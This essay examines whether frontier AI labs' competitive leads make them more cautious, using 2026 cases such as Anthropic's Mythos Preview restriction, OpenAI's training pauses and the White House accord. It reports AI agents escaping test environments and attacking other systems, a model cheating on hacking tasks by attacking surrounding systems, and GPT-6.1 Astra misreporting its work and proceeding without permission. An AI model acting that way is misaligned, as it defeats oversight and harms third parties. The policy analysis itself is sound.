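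OpenAI didn't know how far ahead it was. In November 2022, while it was still testing GPT-4, it launched ChatGPT on an older model. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's leaders had worried a rival would release a chatbot first. OpenAI also asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 would affect competition in the industry. According to the model's system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its tests and risks, they predicted that waiting another six months would make the launch speed up competition less. OpenAI could have waited that long and still been ahead of everyone, but it launched GPT-4 anyway.

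Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was shorter. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, which scores about the same, to the public. On one index, a Chinese model passed that level seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the restriction lasted less than a third of that time. It was still useful, since Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

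But this delayed the model's release, not Anthropic's research. Its own staff had been using the model since February. Limiting access also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on the model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic gave up some sales, but the restriction probably helped protect its lead, so we can't tell whether it would have been as careful if caution had helped its competitors.

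### Stopping after something goes wrong

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 affected research. In July, agents it was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the large run's restart to 28 August.

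OpenAI slowed Astra for a different reason. In early August it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking skills, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the safeguards for that level in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns. On 1 September OpenAI said Astra did meet the critical threshold, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

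OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems instead. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The pause can't explain all of this improvement, because OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training.

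The new security measures soon failed when, on 20 September, an agent found a way to reach a public chatbot from a test environment that should have had no internet access. Five days later OpenAI announced a second pause in training, Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. Condon adds in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

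Three days after that announcement, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. Misreporting its own work would make the model less useful as well as dangerous, so OpenAI may have had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel the release. The company said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and expected those models to be more capable still.

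OpenAI paused work when Anthropic was close behind or level with it, which is evidence against the idea that only a company with a comfortable lead can risk a pause. But in some ways the pauses also sacrificed little. Two weeks is about 7% of China's average lag. Work on Astra never stopped completely, because some of its training already met the stricter security requirements. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers kept running throughout the second pause, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

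Anthropic was also dealing with its own incidents, so OpenAI would have lost less ground to it by pausing. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

OpenAI may also have had a chance to act earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks began. If that is right, the company had the time and information it needed but did not act before its public failure in July.

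### Promises that depend on rivals

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to stop even if other developers continued. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and that federal action on safety had made little progress.

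This is the argument from competition, made by a company near the front of AI development. Anthropic's employees got access to Mythos Preview in the same month, but having one of the world's most capable models did not make the company feel secure enough to keep its promise.

The revised policy still provides for delay, but only when Anthropic believes that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company has thus written into its rules the idea that a lead gives it time to be cautious. It will be hard to hold Anthropic to this, because the company decides whether its lead is large enough. Leads are so hard to measure that it could honestly decide either way, and its closest competitor is usually another American lab.

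Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to loosen its safeguard requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger if another company had already created it, and said that it would then press the US government to regulate.

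Under these clauses, a developer that is six months ahead of a rival has at least six months before that rival can give it a reason to relax its standards, because the rival must first have a model with the dangerous capability. After that, the least careful competitor may influence everyone's standards. An open-weight model seems especially likely to trigger such a clause, because anyone can remove its safeguards. The conditions in OpenAI's version are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

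In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the research and advocacy group that organised the statement, cited the February decision and accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about it. The response shows what a company risks by making a promise and then withdrawing it, which could discourage others from promising anything. The number of signatures doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, most of which had promised less.

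Money adds to the pressure. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its draft share prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence. At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also expect a return.

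### What share goes to safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research and didn't keep it. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to use over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune magazine that it had never received the promised compute. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that it had struggled to get enough compute for its research.

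Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% referred to its compute in mid-2023. If its total compute grew fourfold a year, that amount would be 5% of the total after one year and just over 1% after two. Promising the same share of each year's total would have provided far more compute.

In August 2026 OpenAI gave a different 20% figure, when it estimated that monitoring its models adds about that much to the inference compute it monitors. If a lab used a quarter of its compute to run models under this kind of monitoring, the monitoring would take about 5% of the lab's total. That is a substantial amount of compute, and OpenAI monitors its models even when it isn't pausing anything. But this compute is used to catch bad behaviour as it happens, not to research why models misbehave.

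Changes in staff are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's 150 engineers are a large group to move at once, but nobody can calculate the share of staff effort going to safety without knowing how many people already worked on it and when the 150 will return to products. Economists who model these choices, such as Gan, therefore have to assume a share.

The share of compute that a lab uses for safety also doesn't show the total amount. If a leader has ten times its rival's compute and both use 5% for safety, the leader uses ten times as much, and it could do so without slowing down relative to that rival. If compute leads were already increasing safety work, one would expect to see the effect first in this total, which is the number labs disclose least.

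### Acting together

Most people now calling for a slower pace want everyone to slow down at once. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP summarises their letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace is a good response. IFP found some evidence for the first claim and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two. It also noted that the letter doesn't justify any of them in detail, and that "pacing" could describe many different policies.

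IFP's own version would move resources away from dangerous automated research, but only above a threshold that policymakers had set in advance. People who doubt that AI research will speed up much could accept such a rule, since they would expect it never to apply.

Company leaders joined in during September. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that labs may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI had begun rolling out Astra just days earlier (Fortune, 2026). Amodei published his call for pacing, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea (Parrack). In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed joint action by labs and government measures to change their incentives, and said that concrete proposals for pacing would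 follow soon.

These calls may be insincere, because a company gives up nothing by offering to slow down if everyone else does. But they are also consistent with Gan's model, in which a single lab that cuts its research from 50% of compute to 5% achieves only 28% of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three labs. A company that believed this would be right to ask for a common rule instead of stopping alone. It could show it was sincere by supporting a specific rule that would bind it, but by late October OpenAI had not yet proposed one.

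Governments have so far preferred voluntary measures. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an arrangement that the White House reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. Companies may give the government an advanced model for testing up to 30 days before release. Thirty days could be enough to find an obvious danger, but a company in a hurry can decline.

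On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems
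- an internal team that checks that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, although it says turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

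The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Better audits could still reduce the danger, but labs might offset some of the benefit by racing harder. Suppose audits made safety research 50% more productive. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51% if labs kept to the same pace. But the lower risk would also make racing more attractive, so labs would put 78% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, and the risk would be 59%. Across the cases he tests, this shift cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

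Two of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents. If audits prevent such incidents, they will remove one of the few things that have made a leading lab stop, so the race could speed up even as incidents become rarer. Outside auditors could help companies trust one another to go slowly, since they would see models that rivals can't. However, the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

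Trump has explained why he won't go further. According to Condon, he said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and accused those who wanted it to of trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Parrack draws the opposite conclusion from a large American advantage. Trump's remark also counts against Anthropic's view that a longer lead would make governments more willing to regulate, since he wanted to protect the lead rather than use it to slow down. But the lead was much smaller than the one Anthropic has in mind, so its prediction could still come true. Trump had also just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, so he doesn't reject every kind of caution.

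### What would be a fair test

Six cases can't settle whether leads make developers careful, especially since they aren't all independent. Four come from one company in about ten weeks, and three of those four followed in some way from the discovery that the company's agents had become able and willing to break into other systems.

Leaders also have the most capable models, which can do the most damage when something goes wrong. They may pause more often than followers simply because they meet new dangers first. A survey would then find that being ahead is correlated with caution, even if no developer considered its lead when deciding whether to pause. The right comparison would be a follower with an equally dangerous model, but by the time a follower has one, it has usually learned what to expect from the leader's experience.

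The record is also incomplete. Companies don't have to tell anyone when they drop a model or shorten its tests, so the public probably learns only of the cases that a developer wanted to publicise or couldn't hide. When a company does announce a delay, it can choose how to explain it, and citing safety sounds better than admitting to a shortage of chips or a disappointing product.

To test whether bigger leads bring longer waits before release, researchers would need to know when each frontier model finished training and when employees, outside testers and the public each got access to it. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training ended. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public got a model at the same level. OpenAI's lead in 2022 was larger than Anthropic's in 2026, so these two cases fit the theory. But the two waits are measured from different points in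 development, and two cases would fit many other theories as well. With thirty or forty models, researchers could compare the waits for similarly dangerous models when the closest rival was two months behind and when it was ten months behind.

Those gaps should be the developer's own estimates at the time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT fearing rivals that turned out to be a year behind, so its decision makes sense only given what it believed then. Internal forecasts and board papers would show what a developer believed, and auditors could record it without publishing trade secrets. Researchers would also need each lab's monthly compute, broken down into capability research, safety research, monitoring and serving customers. These figures would show whether a pause freed chips for safety or only for another model.

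Sudden changes in a lead would be more informative than the leads themselves. When a rival unexpectedly releases a strong model, the leader's advantage shrinks within a day, but the dangers of the model it is testing stay the same. If leaders then cut their tests short, competition is the likely reason. The American rule on rented chips may show what happens when a lead grows. If it makes Chinese labs fall much further behind during 2027 and Anthropic's argument is right, American labs will test for longer and Washington will become more willing to regulate them. If the lag grows and neither happens, the pressure to hurry probably comes from other American labs, and a longer national lead would do little to relieve it.
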